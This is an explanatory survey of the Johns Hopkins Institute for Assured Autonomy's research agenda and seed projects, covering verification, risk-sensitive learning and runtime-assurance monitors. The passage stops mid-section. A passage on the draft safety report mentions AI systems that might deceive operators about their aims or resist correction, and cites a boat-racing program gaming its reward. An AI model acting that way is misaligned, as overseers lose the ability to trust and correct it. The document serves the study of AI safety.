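# The research agenda of the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy: technology, ecosystem and policy

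## The institute and its definition of assured autonomy

The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, in Baltimore, Maryland, studies how people can have good reason to trust autonomous systems. These systems make decisions with little or no human supervision, and include delivery drones, self-driving cars and programs that direct city traffic. Johns Hopkins University set up the institute in 2020. Two of the university's divisions run it jointly: the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Laurel, Maryland, which works largely for the US government, and the Whiting School of Engineering in Baltimore. The institute's research agenda has three pillars (technology, ecosystem, and policy and governance), and its first round of funding paid for ten projects under them.

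Anton Dahbura, a computer scientist at the university, and John Forte, a former APL executive, developed the original vision for the institute, according to Johns Hopkins APL's October 2020 announcement, *Johns Hopkins Institute Works to Assure the Nation's AI and Autonomous Systems*. The university committed $30 million, which LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* as an internal investment from the president's office. The institute therefore did not need an outside sponsor to start.

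Dahbura first led the institute with Cara LaPointe, an engineer who managed APL's programme on assured intelligent systems. David Silberberg, also of APL, became research director and ran the selection of the first projects. Johns Hopkins APL's *Marine Robotics Pioneer Bellingham to Lead Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* reported that James Bellingham, who had spent thirty years developing autonomous underwater vehicles, became executive director in 2021, while Dahbura and LaPointe stayed on as directors. Bellingham still held the post in March 2024, when Johns Hopkins APL quoted him on a new AI safety consortium. Hopkins at Home's *How Are Marine Robots Shaping Our Future?*, an undated recording of a talk about his book, gives him the same title. He probably still leads the institute in December 2026, since no successor has come to light, but no source that recent confirms it.

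### Four requirements and three pillars

LaPointe and colleagues write that nobody today can vouch that autonomous systems are always safe, secure, ethical and reliable, or that they always do their intended job. They would call a system "assured" if somebody could vouch for it in this way, and they use the word interchangeably with "trustworthy". They break the idea into four requirements.

An assured system has to be safe and reliable in the open world. This is hard to achieve because nobody can fully explain how models that learn from data reach their outputs, or say where they begin to fail. The system also has to be secure and resilient against attackers, who may break into its software or tamper with what its sensors pick up. For example, a few harmless-looking marks on a stop sign can make an image-recognition program misread it. An assured system also has to integrate seamlessly with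 people, older technology and other autonomous systems, so it must behave predictably around them. Finally, it has to be ethical and benefit everyone in society, including the most vulnerable.

The technology pillar covers two of these requirements, safety with reliability and security with resilience. The ecosystem pillar covers seamless integration, and the policy and governance pillar covers ethics and benefit.

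LaPointe and colleagues describe current work on these problems as piecemeal and object to that approach. They argue that autonomy will reach its full potential only if researchers understand how the three pillars affect one another. They illustrate this with a day in the life of a Baltimore police officer in 2035, told first as a success and then again with failures. An automatic locking system confines two gunmen to one part of a railway station in the first version, but locks the victims in with them in the second. The second outcome can be read as a failure in all three pillars: the image analysis was wrong about who was where, the designers did not allow for how people move in a panic, and someone gave a machine the authority to lock people in.

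However, LaPointe and colleagues do not spell out that reading, and in none of their imagined failures does a repair in one pillar cause damage in another. The argument needs such cases, because if the problems did not interact, handling them one at a time might be slow but would do no harm. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) gives a better example. Cars that share data with each other and with the road may make driving safer, but the sharing also puts their occupants' privacy at risk, and an engineer thinking only of safety would have no reason to hesitate to adopt it.

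### The ten seed projects

The institute chose its first projects after a university-wide call for proposals. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Advancing Safety of AI and Autonomous Machines in Society* (2021), the projects ran for two years from early 2020 and shared $6.5 million, an average of $650,000 each. Every team had at least one investigator from APL and at least one from the Whiting School.

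| Pillar | Project | Investigators from APL | Investigators from the Whiting School, unless marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Identifying Factors to Explain the Behavior of Deep Learning Systems | Anna Buczak | Mark Dredze |
| Technology | Regression Analysis for Autonomy Performance Comparison | Paul Stankiewicz | Marin Kobilarov |
| Technology | Verified Assured Learning for Unmanned Embedded Systems (VALUES) | Aurora Schmidt | Greg Hager, Marin Kobilarov |
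| Technology | Physical Domain Adversarial Machine Learning for Visual Object Recognition | Philippe Burlina | Yinzhi Cao, Alan Yuille |
| Technology | Risk-Sensitive Adversarial Learning for Autonomous Systems | Ryan Gardner | Raman Arora |
| Ecosystem | Runtime Assurance of Distributed Intelligent Control Systems (RADICS) | Tamim Sookoor | Yair Amir |
| Ecosystem | Assuring Autonomous Airspace Operations | Lanier Watkins | Louis Whitcomb |
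| Policy and governance | Assured Autonomous Vehicle Policy | Joshua Mueller | Tak Igusa; Johnathon Ehsani and Jeff Michael (Bloomberg School of Public Health) |
| Policy and governance | Fairness and Privacy Attacks in AI for Health Care and Automotive Systems | Philippe Burlina | Yinzhi Cao |
| Policy and governance | Socially Aware Robot Navigation in Human Environments | I-Jeng Wang | Chien-Ming Huang |

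Half of the projects fall under technology. Some of the placements are debatable, and LaPointe and colleagues acknowledge that solutions may span more than one pillar. The project on robots that move politely among people would fit under ecosystem at least as well as under policy, and an attack on private data is a security problem under any pillar.

The institute argued against piecemeal work, but it began with ten separate teams, which is a rather piecemeal approach. LaPointe and colleagues did plan larger demonstrations in autonomous vehicles, safe cities and health care, where researchers would try out assurance tools in real settings. Those demonstrations would have been the natural place to study how the pillars interact.

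### The draft report on AI safety and assurance

I-Jeng Wang, the APL investigator on the robot navigation project, also worked with Aryeh Englander on a survey of the whole field for the institute's managers, policy makers and engineers. *IAA Report on AI Safety and Assurance* is their unfinished draft from the spring of 2021. It contains an overview by both men, one chapter by Englander alone, and headings for 21 unwritten chapters.

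The draft defines assurance as "justified confidence that the system will perform as expected", a definition from the University of York in England, which runs its own programme on assuring autonomy. The draft deals mainly with autonomous systems that use machine learning, a family of methods that detect patterns in data and use them to make predictions or decisions. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a course of action from rewards and punishments, for example by playing a game many times and receiving a reward for each win. Many recent systems rely on deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of connected nodes, each with numerical weights. Training scores the network's output against an objective and adjusts the weights, possibly millions of times.

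Verification means determining that a system meets its operational and design requirements, while validation means showing that it performs as expected and meets its users' needs. A system can pass verification and still fail validation if its requirements are wrong.

Wang and Englander explain that engineers had a workable routine for both with older software. They worked with experts in the field of use to list nearly everything that could go wrong, then designed the software to avoid those failures. They proved some of its properties mathematically and tested the product in conditions close to those it would meet. If they could not fix a problem, they narrowed the conditions of use until it no longer mattered. The routine was expensive and took many rounds, but it could reduce a product's risk to a level that regulators accept.

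Machine learning upsets this routine at several points. A self-driving car in a busy city faces far more situations than an aircraft autopilot does on runways and in open air, so the list of possible mishaps becomes too long to write. Learning programs also search a huge space of solutions and find ones that nobody foresaw. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional observers took for a coding error, but it helped the program win. The models are too complex for anyone to read and check. Some keep learning after deployment, so the system in use is not quite the one engineers tested. Behaviour is even harder to predict when several such systems interact with each other and with people.

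These are good reasons why the old routine fails, but they apply to some systems more than others. A network that reads medical scans, with its weights fixed after training, poses no problem of continued learning and few problems of interaction. Wang and Englander use health informatics as their example of a passive system, one that mostly perceives and predicts.

They then list nine challenges without matching them to the seed projects, but the subjects overlap enough to show which areas the institute funded. On a fairly generous reading, seven of the nine challenges have at least one relevant project.

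Unfamiliar inputs are one of the seven. A model will eventually meet a situation that its training data did not cover, and VALUES and RADICS are meant to keep a system safe when that happens. The project on explaining deep learning falls under interpretability, the problem of finding out why a model gave the output it did. Security covers altered inputs that trick a model, corrupted training data and other attacks. It includes the projects on physical attacks, risk-sensitive learning, and fairness and privacy. The robot navigation project falls under human-machine interaction, which includes predicting what people will do and keeping them from trusting a machine too much or too little.

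Safety engineering is an older discipline with its own tools for tracing how failures arise, and Wang and Englander think it needs substantial revision for systems that learn. RADICS and the airspace project are the closest to safety engineering. The draft treats testing, evaluation, verification and validation as a single challenge, which the regression and VALUES projects address. The vehicle policy project addresses governance, which includes the question of who is responsible for an accident.

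Two challenges have no project of their own. One is specification, the difficulty of stating an objective that captures what the designer wants. It is also the subject of the only chapter Englander wrote in full. His best-known example is a boat-racing game in which researchers used reinforcement learning to train a program to maximise its score. The game gave points for hitting certain waypoints, and the program learned to circle in a spot where it could hit them endlessly without finishing the race. A robot that knocks things over while crossing a room, because its instructions didn't rule that out, has a related fault.

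Some researchers have responded by having the program infer what people want. It may imitate human demonstrations, work out an objective from people's choices, or learn the objective while a person helps it with the task. Englander objects that these methods typically assume people know their true objective and act on it, which is doubtful. Among the seed projects, risk-sensitive learning comes closest to the problem because it changes how much danger a program will accept in pursuit of its goal, but it doesn't settle how to state that goal.

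The other challenge that none of the ten projects addresses is the long-term control of advanced AI. Wang and Englander worry about systems capable enough to outsmart their designers, and Englander also worries about systems that deceive their operators about their aims or resist correction. The institute chose the projects about a year before the draft, so it was not ignoring the draft's advice. The first round focused on drones, vehicles, hospitals and city infrastructure, where the systems were already in use or close to it.

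The lack of work on specification matters more for the institute's own definition, because nobody can vouch that a system always does what it is supposed to do without first specifying what that is.

### Comparison with other definitions

Topcu and colleagues' report for the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that brings computing researchers together, came out of three workshops in 2019 and 2020. LaPointe attended all three, Dahbura attended the second, and Ashley Llorens of APL was one of the organisers. As this overlap would suggest, the institute's definition resembles the report's in breadth, since both include security, ethics and policy. But Topcu and colleagues describe assured autonomy as understanding and mitigating risks, which implies that some risk will remain. They also hold that assurance depends on context and is never final. An argument that a system is safe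 holds only for a given environment, under given assumptions, and against the faults and threats that its makers considered. LaPointe and colleagues attach no such conditions to their "always".

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a programme also called Assured Autonomy. It aimed to provide continual assurance of "learning-enabled, cyber-physical systems", meaning computer-controlled physical machines with learned components. Its scope was much narrower than the institute's and did not include ethics or public benefit.

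The narrowness has advantages, as one paper on the programme's website shows. *A formal safety net for waypoint-following in ground robots* (2019) presents a mathematical model of a robot that drives from point to point, and proves that a robot which fits the model stays safe and makes progress within its speed limits. From the model, the researchers derived a monitor, a small program that checks during operation whether the robot still complies. The controller can be anything, including an untrusted program. The guarantee holds as long as the waypoints are safe and the physical assumptions are true. The assumptions held in experiments, though compliance with the model traded off against performance.

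A robot can plainly pass or fail here, but it is less clear whether one could pass or fail the institute's definition. In the bad version of the story of the police officer, a delivery drone smashes through the window of the children's room. Suppose the chance of such a crash is *p* on each delivery, independently of the others. The chance of *n* deliveries without a crash is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that *p* is below one in a million, the maker needs about three million deliveries in a row without a crash. Strictly speaking, the count has to start again if the maker changes the software or sends the drone to a different kind of neighbourhood. If the drone must *always* be safe, *p* has to be zero, and no number of deliveries can establish that.

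Read literally, then, the definition excludes any system that crashes even once, and no amount of testing can show that a system meets it. A mathematical proof can show this only for a model of the world, as with the robot. The York definition is less strict because justified confidence comes in degrees, and three million good flights would justify a fair amount of it. But it does not specify how much confidence is enough or whose expectations count. In the institute's short 2021 statement of its goals, which is close to York's wording, autonomous systems should operate as expected, respond safely to unexpected inputs, withstand corruption by adversaries and integrate seamlessly into society. Each of these goals could become a test if someone added numbers and conditions.

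A test of being ethical and beneficial to all is harder to define. Topcu and colleagues point out that autonomous trucks may benefit companies, shareholders and other road users while harming truck drivers and their families, without violating anyone's legal rights. Such trucks are ruled out if "all" is read strictly, but a looser reading requires a rule for weighing one group's gain against another's loss, which LaPointe and colleagues do not offer.

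The definition can still serve as a list of what an argument for trusting a system should cover. Topcu and colleagues didn't offer a pass mark either, and they called the lack of clear requirements a serious bottleneck for verification. Without clear requirements, each of the ten seed project teams had to choose its own requirement to test against.

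## The technology pillar: making learned systems reliable and secure

The five technology teams set out to catch failures that software updates introduce, prove that a system is safe, train systems to avoid bad outcomes, protect image recognition from obstructions, and explain a network's decisions. Of the papers discussed below, only the training paper lists the institute as its funder.

### Comparing two versions of a system

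Developers constantly change the software of an autonomous system, and a change that repairs one fault may cause another. Paul Stankiewicz of APL and Marin Kobilarov of the Whiting School addressed this problem in the regression analysis project. "Regression" here means a loss of performance from one version to the next, not the statistical technique.

*Identifying Performance Regression Conditions for Testing & Evaluation of Autonomous Systems* (Stankiewicz and Kobilarov, 2021) presents a method for finding such losses. Engineers can use it without reading the system's code, but they need to score the system's behaviour in simulated scenarios. The paper's authors and subject match the seed project, but its funding is harder to trace. The US National Science Foundation lists the paper under its award 1931821. Stankiewicz's doctoral dissertation, *Path Planning and Performance Evaluation Strategies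 for Marine Robotic Systems* (2022), describes the method at greater length and acknowledges APL's support but does not mention the institute. The institute may well have paid for part of the work, but not all of it.

The engineers first choose which test conditions to vary, such as the speed and heading of another vessel, and a rule that gives each simulated run a score between 0 and 1. They then run thousands of scenarios on each version. Random scenarios would waste many runs on situations where nothing interesting happens, so a program picks the more useful ones. It rates each candidate as follows:

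*usefulness = 1 × (average distance to the nearest scenarios already run) + 5 × (1 − predicted score) + 4 × (upper bound − lower bound of the prediction)*

The program therefore favours scenarios that the system will probably fail and, to a lesser degree, those that are hard to predict or unlike any tried so far. Because the two versions have different weaknesses, the program chooses different scenarios for each, so subtracting one set of scores from the other is not a valid comparison.

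Stankiewicz and Kobilarov solve this by fitting a statistical model called a quantile random forest to each version's scores. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts a scenario by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the other vessel is faster than 10 metres per second, until it reaches a group of similar test scenarios. An ordinary forest predicts an average of the scores in those groups. The quantile version keeps the individual scores, so it can also give lower and upper bounds between which the true score should fall 95% of the time.

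Each model then predicts how its version would have scored on the other version's scenarios. Suppose the old version scored 0.8 in some scenario, and the model of the new version predicts 0.5, with bounds of 0.35 and 0.6. The predicted change is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The bounds give a worst case of 0.35 − 0.8 = −0.45 and a best case of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so even the best case is a loss. An engineer who wants to see only the losses predicted with confidence can sort by the best case, and one who wants to avoid missing any can sort by the worst.

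Finally, the method clusters the scenarios with predicted losses, first by the size of the loss and then by where they fall in the range of test conditions. The engineers get a few groups instead of thousands of numbers, and each group describes a kind of situation that the new version handles worse.

Stankiewicz first tried this on randomly generated score functions, for which he could calculate the true change. He compared the forest with a five-layer neural network and with a Gaussian process, which interpolates smoothly between known points. The forest beat the Gaussian process throughout, but the neural network did slightly better than the forest on large samples. Typically only 1 to 2% of the forest's predictions fell outside its 95% bounds. Stankiewicz considers this a strength, but well-calibrated bounds would miss 5% of the time, so these were wider than necessary. An engineer who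 looks only at the best case will get few false alarms but overlook some small, real losses.

He then applied the method to the planning software of a self-steering 29-foot inflatable boat. The boat has to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, which often require one vessel to give way and the other to hold its course. In 3,000 simulated encounters, the program varied the other vessel's heading, speed and sideways offset. The boat never collided, but it came too close when a fast vessel overtook it on a nearly parallel course and ignored the rules. The boat had to hold its course until the other vessel had clearly failed to give way, which left it little time to react.

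The proposed repair let the boat speed up in an emergency. This helped in the overtaking scenarios, but the analysis showed that it also introduced a new failure when the other vessel approached at 11 to 12 metres per second, at an angle on the border between overtaking and crossing. The old version kept its speed, turned to starboard and let the other vessel pass. The new version accelerated as it turned to starboard, which put it on a parallel course at almost the same speed as the other vessel. It then wavered between passing ahead and turning a full circle, while the other vessel kept forcing it onward.

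When Stankiewicz held back some of the results and had the models predict them, the predicted changes were off by 0.015 on average, and 2.9% fell outside the bounds. The average is less impressive than it looks, because the original version scored 0.9 or more in roughly four-fifths of its scenarios, so many of them probably had little change to predict. The herding failure is better evidence for the method, because a developer who rechecked only the overtaking scenarios would have missed it. Tests written by hand might have missed it too, because a set of 64 encounters devised by experts and former ship captains covered only a small part of the possible conditions.

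If both versions still run, engineers could instead put them through the same scenarios and subtract the actual scores, without any prediction. The models save simulation time and are most useful when a second run is impossible, for example because a competitor has released only its test results. Both methods only compare the two versions, so a new version that is no worse than the old one in any scenario may still be unsafe. The comparison also depends on the simulator. Stankiewicz left out fixed obstacles and the effects of the environment, so his tests could not reveal failures that those might cause. He also tested the boat in 14 encounters on the Chesapeake Bay, but the other vessels were virtual.

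### Proving that a network is safe

Simulations leave gaps between the scenarios engineers test, however many they run. Formal verification closes these gaps by proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement for every input in a defined set. VALUES, the project of Greg Hager and Kobilarov at the Whiting School and Aurora Schmidt at APL, aimed to do this. According to Johns Hopkins APL, the team wanted to guarantee the safety of systems that learn and adapt in situations their designers did not anticipate. They planned an architecture that would control an unmanned vehicle, assess its decisions and keep them safe, and they had a testbed of vehicles to try it on. No paper that names VALUES has been found, though the team may have published its results without using the name.

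Schmidt also worked on a closely related problem at APL. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes that work as an APL effort and does not mention the institute, so the results are not the institute's. The APL team had previously designed fallback controllers, which take over from the main controller when a collision is imminent. Because the two controllers could interfere with each other and keep a vehicle from reaching its goal, the team tried to prove that the neural network itself was safe.

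In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network on a simplified game. Two aircraft fly toward each other at the same constant horizontal speed, and each can only accelerate up or down. The network controls one aircraft, and the other, the intruder, tries to hit it. The network's aircraft can accelerate a little harder than the intruder and has to escape while changing its altitude as little as possible. The network was tiny, with two hidden layers of 16 units and fewer than 400 adjustable weights.

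In some situations, the aircraft can still escape at the next step whatever it does now. In a critical situation, it can escape only if it picks a suitable acceleration immediately. If the network chooses correctly in every critical situation, the aircraft will never enter one where escape is no longer certain, so the proof had to cover only the critical situations.

The researchers divided the possible situations into 23.2 million cells by relative altitude, relative vertical speed and time until the aircraft meet. Only 185,000 cells (0.8%) were critical. They translated the network into logical and arithmetic conditions and gave these to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all the conditions at once. For each critical cell, the solver searched for a situation in which the network would choose an unsafe acceleration. If such a solver establishes that no such situation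 exists, the whole cell is safe, including the points nobody simulated.

The solver proved 21,400 critical cells safe, about 12% of the total. Over 90% of the other 163,600 had a counterexample, a situation in which the network's choice can lead to a collision. The network therefore fails somewhere in roughly four out of five critical cells.

Each of the 21,400 proofs shows only that the network chooses correctly in one cell and will still have a safe option at the next step. It may then enter another critical cell and choose wrongly, so a guarantee against all collisions requires every critical cell to pass. A single bad situation is enough to fail a cell, so the failed cells are not necessarily dangerous throughout.

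Genin and colleagues also sampled scenarios at random and found that only 9.9% ever visited a critical cell. They present this as good news, and it is partly reassuring, because a scenario that starts safely and never becomes critical cannot end in a collision. The network can therefore have crashed in at most 9.9% of the sample, and probably crashed in far fewer. But 9.9% is about a hundred thousand times the one-in-a-million crash rate used earlier as an example target for delivery drones. The figure also comes from sampling, which verification should make unnecessary, and a clever intruder could head for the critical cells on purpose.

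The experiment did succeed as a test of the method. The researchers had asked whether anyone could verify a collision-avoidance network even in principle, and they mapped in detail where theirs was safe and where it was not. Earlier work had mostly proved narrower statements. Genin and colleagues count about 50 verified properties for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One is that the network raises no alert when the intruding aircraft is distant and much slower. Each of these properties covers only a single decision, but a collision may result from a long series of decisions.

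Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via dL*, went further by combining a proof about the aircraft's motion with a check of the network. The combined result holds for an unlimited time. They examined eight existing networks for vertical collision avoidance and found six of them unsafe. The other two were safe if the intruder flew level, but they found crashes when it did not. The motion proof drew on earlier APL work, a 2017 proof by a group that included Kouskoulas, Schmidt and Ryan Gardner.

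By 2024, researchers could prove the safety of a small controller over a whole flight if it was safe, but most of the networks they checked were unsafe. Better solvers will not change that, because they cannot prove that an unsafe network is safe. The networks have to become safer, which depends on how engineers train them.

### Training systems to avoid bad outcomes

Reinforcement learning normally maximises the average total reward. A robot that usually arrives quickly but occasionally hits someone can have a higher average reward than a slower robot that never does, unless the designer sets a large enough penalty for accidents. Raman Arora of the Whiting School and Gardner of APL led the project on risk-sensitive learning, which aimed to make programs give more weight to bad outcomes. Both co-wrote *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022),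 which lists the institute as its funder.

In their method, a program attempts its task 30 times, ranks the attempts by total reward, and then learns more from some than from others. The weights come from the slope of the function

*w(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + η)*

where *p* is the rank of an attempt, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and η sets the degree of pessimism. If η is zero, every attempt counts equally, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If η is 0.5, an attempt at the 10th percentile counts about 3.6 times as much as one at the 90th.

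Markowitz and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI in which a robot moves among randomly placed obstacles. They used three tasks and two types of robot, for a total of six environments. In five, a program with η at 0.5 earned more total reward than two standard methods and had a lower cost, a measure that reflects mishaps. In the sixth, it needed a milder η of 0.25 to do both. When the researchers limited the average cost, their method earned more reward than the competing methods at that limit in all six environments. Training was 13 to 16% slower than with one of the standard methods.

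Caution increased reward here, although one might expect the opposite. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that a pessimistic program explores more and keeps working on whatever it does worst, while an optimistic one keeps improving what it already does well. They also tried a weighting that imitates how people judge gains and losses, but plain pessimism worked better.

These programs are safer than their rivals but still far from assured, because the researchers limited only the average penalty and set the limit at half of what a program unaware of the penalties would incur. The experiments also had no opponent, although the project planned to use game theory in an adversarial setting. Johns Hopkins APL's *Robust and Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, an undated research page, lists risk-sensitive learning among current topics and mentions close collaboration with the institute's researchers.

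### Recognising partly hidden objects

Verification works for the aircraft because a collision is easy to define in terms of positions, but nobody can write a formula for all the arrangements of pixels that show a pedestrian. Researchers can prove that small changes to one image will not alter a network's output, but those proofs don't cover larger changes, such as a sticker on a sign or a van in front of a cyclist.

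Yinzhi Cao and Alan Yuille of the Whiting School and Philippe Burlina of APL led the project on such obstructions, both deliberate and accidental. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, He and colleagues, 2020) addresses the accidental kind, starting from the finding that standard image networks cope badly with partly hidden objects. It replaces the network's last stage, which classifies the image from detected features, with a model that represents an object as an arrangement of parts. If a wall hides a car's wheels, the model can still recognise the car because the windows and roof are in the right places relative to each other. Yuille co-wrote the paper and its subject matches the seed project, but it appeared in March 2020, soon after the project began, so most of the work was probably older.

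A network that recognizes partly hidden objects could still fail against attacks. A wall only removes information, while an attacker can design a patch to look like evidence for the wrong answer. A network that discounts whatever doesn't fit the object might handle both, but an attacker who knows how it works can look for a patch that does fit.

Yuille, in *Robust Object Detection Under Occlusion with Compositional Generative Networks*, also objects to the way researchers usually test image recognition. They train on one part of a fixed collection of images and test on the rest. Both parts then lack the same rare but important events, and no finite collection can capture all the combinations that occur in the real world. He calls for tougher tests, including images unlike those used in training. Stankiewicz's adaptive search for failures addresses much the same problem, but a ship's speed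 and heading are easier to vary than everything that might appear in a photograph.

### Explaining a network's decisions

Anna Buczak of APL and Mark Dredze of the Whiting School led the project on explaining deep learning. The plan was to explore three methods. The first infers which inputs cause a decision. For example, a network that rates a patient as high-risk might be responding to the patient's blood pressure, or merely to the hospital ward that sent the record. The second generates rules that describe the network's behaviour, such as "if the gap is under 20 metres and closing, brake". The third selects passages of text that justify a prediction, which would suit a network that reads medical notes.

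Johns Hopkins APL's announcement presents such explanations as a way to earn people's trust. Whether that trust is justified depends on how accurately the explanations reflect what produced the network's answer. A passage that would convince a doctor may not be what led the network to its answer. Testing for causes guards against this better, because researchers can change an input and see whether the decision changes.

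Rules have a different weakness because the simplicity that makes them readable also means they will disagree with the network somewhere. Where they disagree matters more than how often. In Genin and colleagues' experiment, only 0.8% of cells were critical, so a set of rules could match the network in 99% of all cells and still be wrong about what it does in every critical one.

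## The ecosystem pillar: autonomous systems in city traffic and airspace

The ecosystem pillar studies what happens when many systems share a city or an airspace, whereas most of the technology projects examined one system at a time. For LaPointe and colleagues, seamless integration with people, older technology and other autonomous systems also requires that people can understand and override a system's decisions.

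In an interview with Uncrewed Systems Technology (2023), LaPointe said that designers cannot remove all risk from a system that uses AI, so its operators need monitors and governors while it runs. She added that considering the safety of each system in isolation is not enough. The pillar's two seed projects, on traffic lights and drones, addressed both points.

### Two controllers for one set of traffic lights

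Tamim Sookoor of APL and Yair Amir of the Whiting School led RADICS, which aimed to keep AI-controlled city infrastructure safe. Wheatman, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *RADICS* and test it on simulated traffic lights. Their paper names the institute, so this result belongs to the institute's work.

RADICS uses runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches to a trusted fallback when the system nears an unsafe state. Engineers accept that the main controller may fail, rather than proving in advance that it is safe. The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, which was originally a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the architecture to a driving instructor's car, with two steering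 wheels and two sets of brakes. In some early versions, the fallback stayed in charge until someone reset the system by hand. RADICS returns control automatically, so it must also determine when switching back is safe.

Wheatman and colleagues simulated a two-by-two grid of intersections, with cars entering on eight roads. The safe controller is a timer that cycles through the lights so that each car waits at most once per intersection. The learned controller is a deep neural network trained by reinforcement learning for about a week, with 500 cars an hour entering on each road. Under those conditions, it moved traffic about 10% faster than the timer.

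One monitor measures the current average speed of all the cars. Every 10 seconds of simulated time, the other uses the recent inflow of cars to simulate the next 100 seconds and forecast the average speed. The timer takes over if either speed is below 4 metres per second. The network gets control back when both speeds are above 5 metres per second and at least 60 seconds have passed.

The test simulated about 42 minutes of traffic. Traffic was normal for the first 17 minutes. In the five-minute anomaly that followed, one road still carried 500 cars an hour, but the other seven carried only 100 each. Traffic then returned to normal for 20 minutes. The table gives the average speeds in metres per second.

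| Controller | Whole run | Before the anomaly | During the anomaly | After the anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer only | 5.65 | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 |
| Learned controller only | 5.53 | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 |
| Both controllers, speed monitor only | 5.76 | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 |
| Both controllers, both monitors | 5.94 | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 |

The anomaly cut the traffic by 70%, from 4,000 cars an hour to 1,200, but traffic under the learned controller slowed by almost half. Wheatman and colleagues chose this case because nobody would expect fewer cars to cause a failure. They don't diagnose the failure, but it probably happened because the network had trained only on equal flows from all eight roads. It had never been rewarded for handling one busy road and seven quiet ones, and may have kept giving green lights to nearly empty roads while a queue grew on the busy one. The timer depends much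 less on the pattern of traffic. The researchers admit that the network had too little training, but they expect every learned system to have similar gaps.

With only the speed monitor, control switched back and forth between the network and the timer. The timer cleared the congestion, the speed rose, and the network regained control, although the traffic was still of the kind it couldn't handle. The speed then fell until the timer took over again. A waiting period slows this cycle but cannot end it if the anomaly outlasts the wait. The forecasting monitor ended the cycle by checking how the network would perform in the current traffic before returning control. It also detected the problem sooner.

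The combined systems performed worse after the anomaly began than their averages for the whole run suggest. From the start of the anomaly to the end of the test, the timer averaged 5.68 metres per second, the system with one monitor 5.44, and the system with both 5.74. The one-monitor system's overall lead over the timer therefore came entirely from the 17 minutes before the anomaly. The system with both monitors stayed ahead of the timer, but by only 1%, compared with 5% over the whole run. If anomalies were much more frequent than in this test, the plain timer might be the better choice.

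The forecasts were probably also more accurate than they would be on a real street, because the monitor used a simulation to predict simulated traffic. Wheatman and colleagues call this monitor rudimentary. They would like future versions to measure how closely a situation resembles the training data and how near the network is to choosing a different action.

### What the fallback has to be able to do

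RADICS works only if no single decision can cause a total failure. The speed monitor reacts only after a decline has begun, which is soon enough for a traffic jam that builds up over minutes but too late for a car that swerves into a wall. Wheatman and colleagues say this probably rules out using RADICS for self-driving cars. This limitation matters for the institute because LaPointe and colleagues list autonomous vehicles among its core domains.

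Other forms of runtime assurance can handle faster failures by checking a command before the machine carries it out. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that keeps a sequence of safe moves in reserve and allows a new command only if such a sequence will still exist afterwards. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft never collided. Runtime assurance can therefore work for vehicles, though they need a different monitor from the one in RADICS.

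The other precondition is an acceptable fallback. Ideally, engineers can prove it is safe, but Wheatman and colleagues would also accept whatever method a city already uses. They argue that the combined system would then fail no more often than the existing one.

This holds only if the fallback can recover from any situation the learned controller leaves behind. A timer that has run a city's lights for years has a good record with the queues that form under a timer, but a network may leave much worse ones. In the experiment, traffic averaged 5.90 metres per second during the anomaly when the timer had controlled the lights throughout, but only 5.06 under the system with both monitors, partly because the timer first had to clear the congestion left by the network.

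The switch away from the untrusted controller can come too late if the system simulates that controller only a little way ahead and switches when the simulation ends in an unsafe state. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a small example. The untrusted controller moves a vehicle from state A to state B, which is itself safe, but from B every available action leads to a crash. A one-step simulation from A ends in B and detects no danger, and once the vehicle is in B, the crash is unavoidable. A longer simulation doesn't solve the problem in general, because an unavoidable crash may still lie beyond its end.

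The remedy is to switch before the vehicle leaves what Miller and colleagues call a recoverable set. This is a set *R* of states such that

- *R* contains no unsafe state, and
- from every state in *R*, the fallback's next action leads to another state in *R*.

If the untrusted controller may act only when its next state is also in *R*, the fallback can always take over and keep the system safe. RADICS follows a similar principle, since its designers say the switch must leave the fallback enough time to recover. But they don't explain why they chose a threshold of 4 metres per second, or what speed would count as failure of the grid. If failure meant 3 metres per second, and traffic could slow by another 1.5 after the switch, the threshold would have to be at least 4.5. The experiment shows that RADICS can limit a slowdown, but without these numbers it cannot show that the system was safe.

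A recoverable set can also make the switch too cautious, because some states outside it are harmless as long as the untrusted controller stays in control. Miller and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to decide when to switch, penalizing safety violations so heavily that any run with one has a negative total reward. In simulations of vehicles and aircraft following a leader, the learned rule caused no violations, while the rules that looked ahead caused some. It often let the untrusted controller run more than 50% longer, though in two of the five kinds of scenario a rule that looked ahead used that controller more. The mathematical guarantee applies only to the best possible switching rule, which training may not find. Using a learned program to decide when to switch away from another learned program therefore brings back some of the original problem.

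### From four intersections to a city

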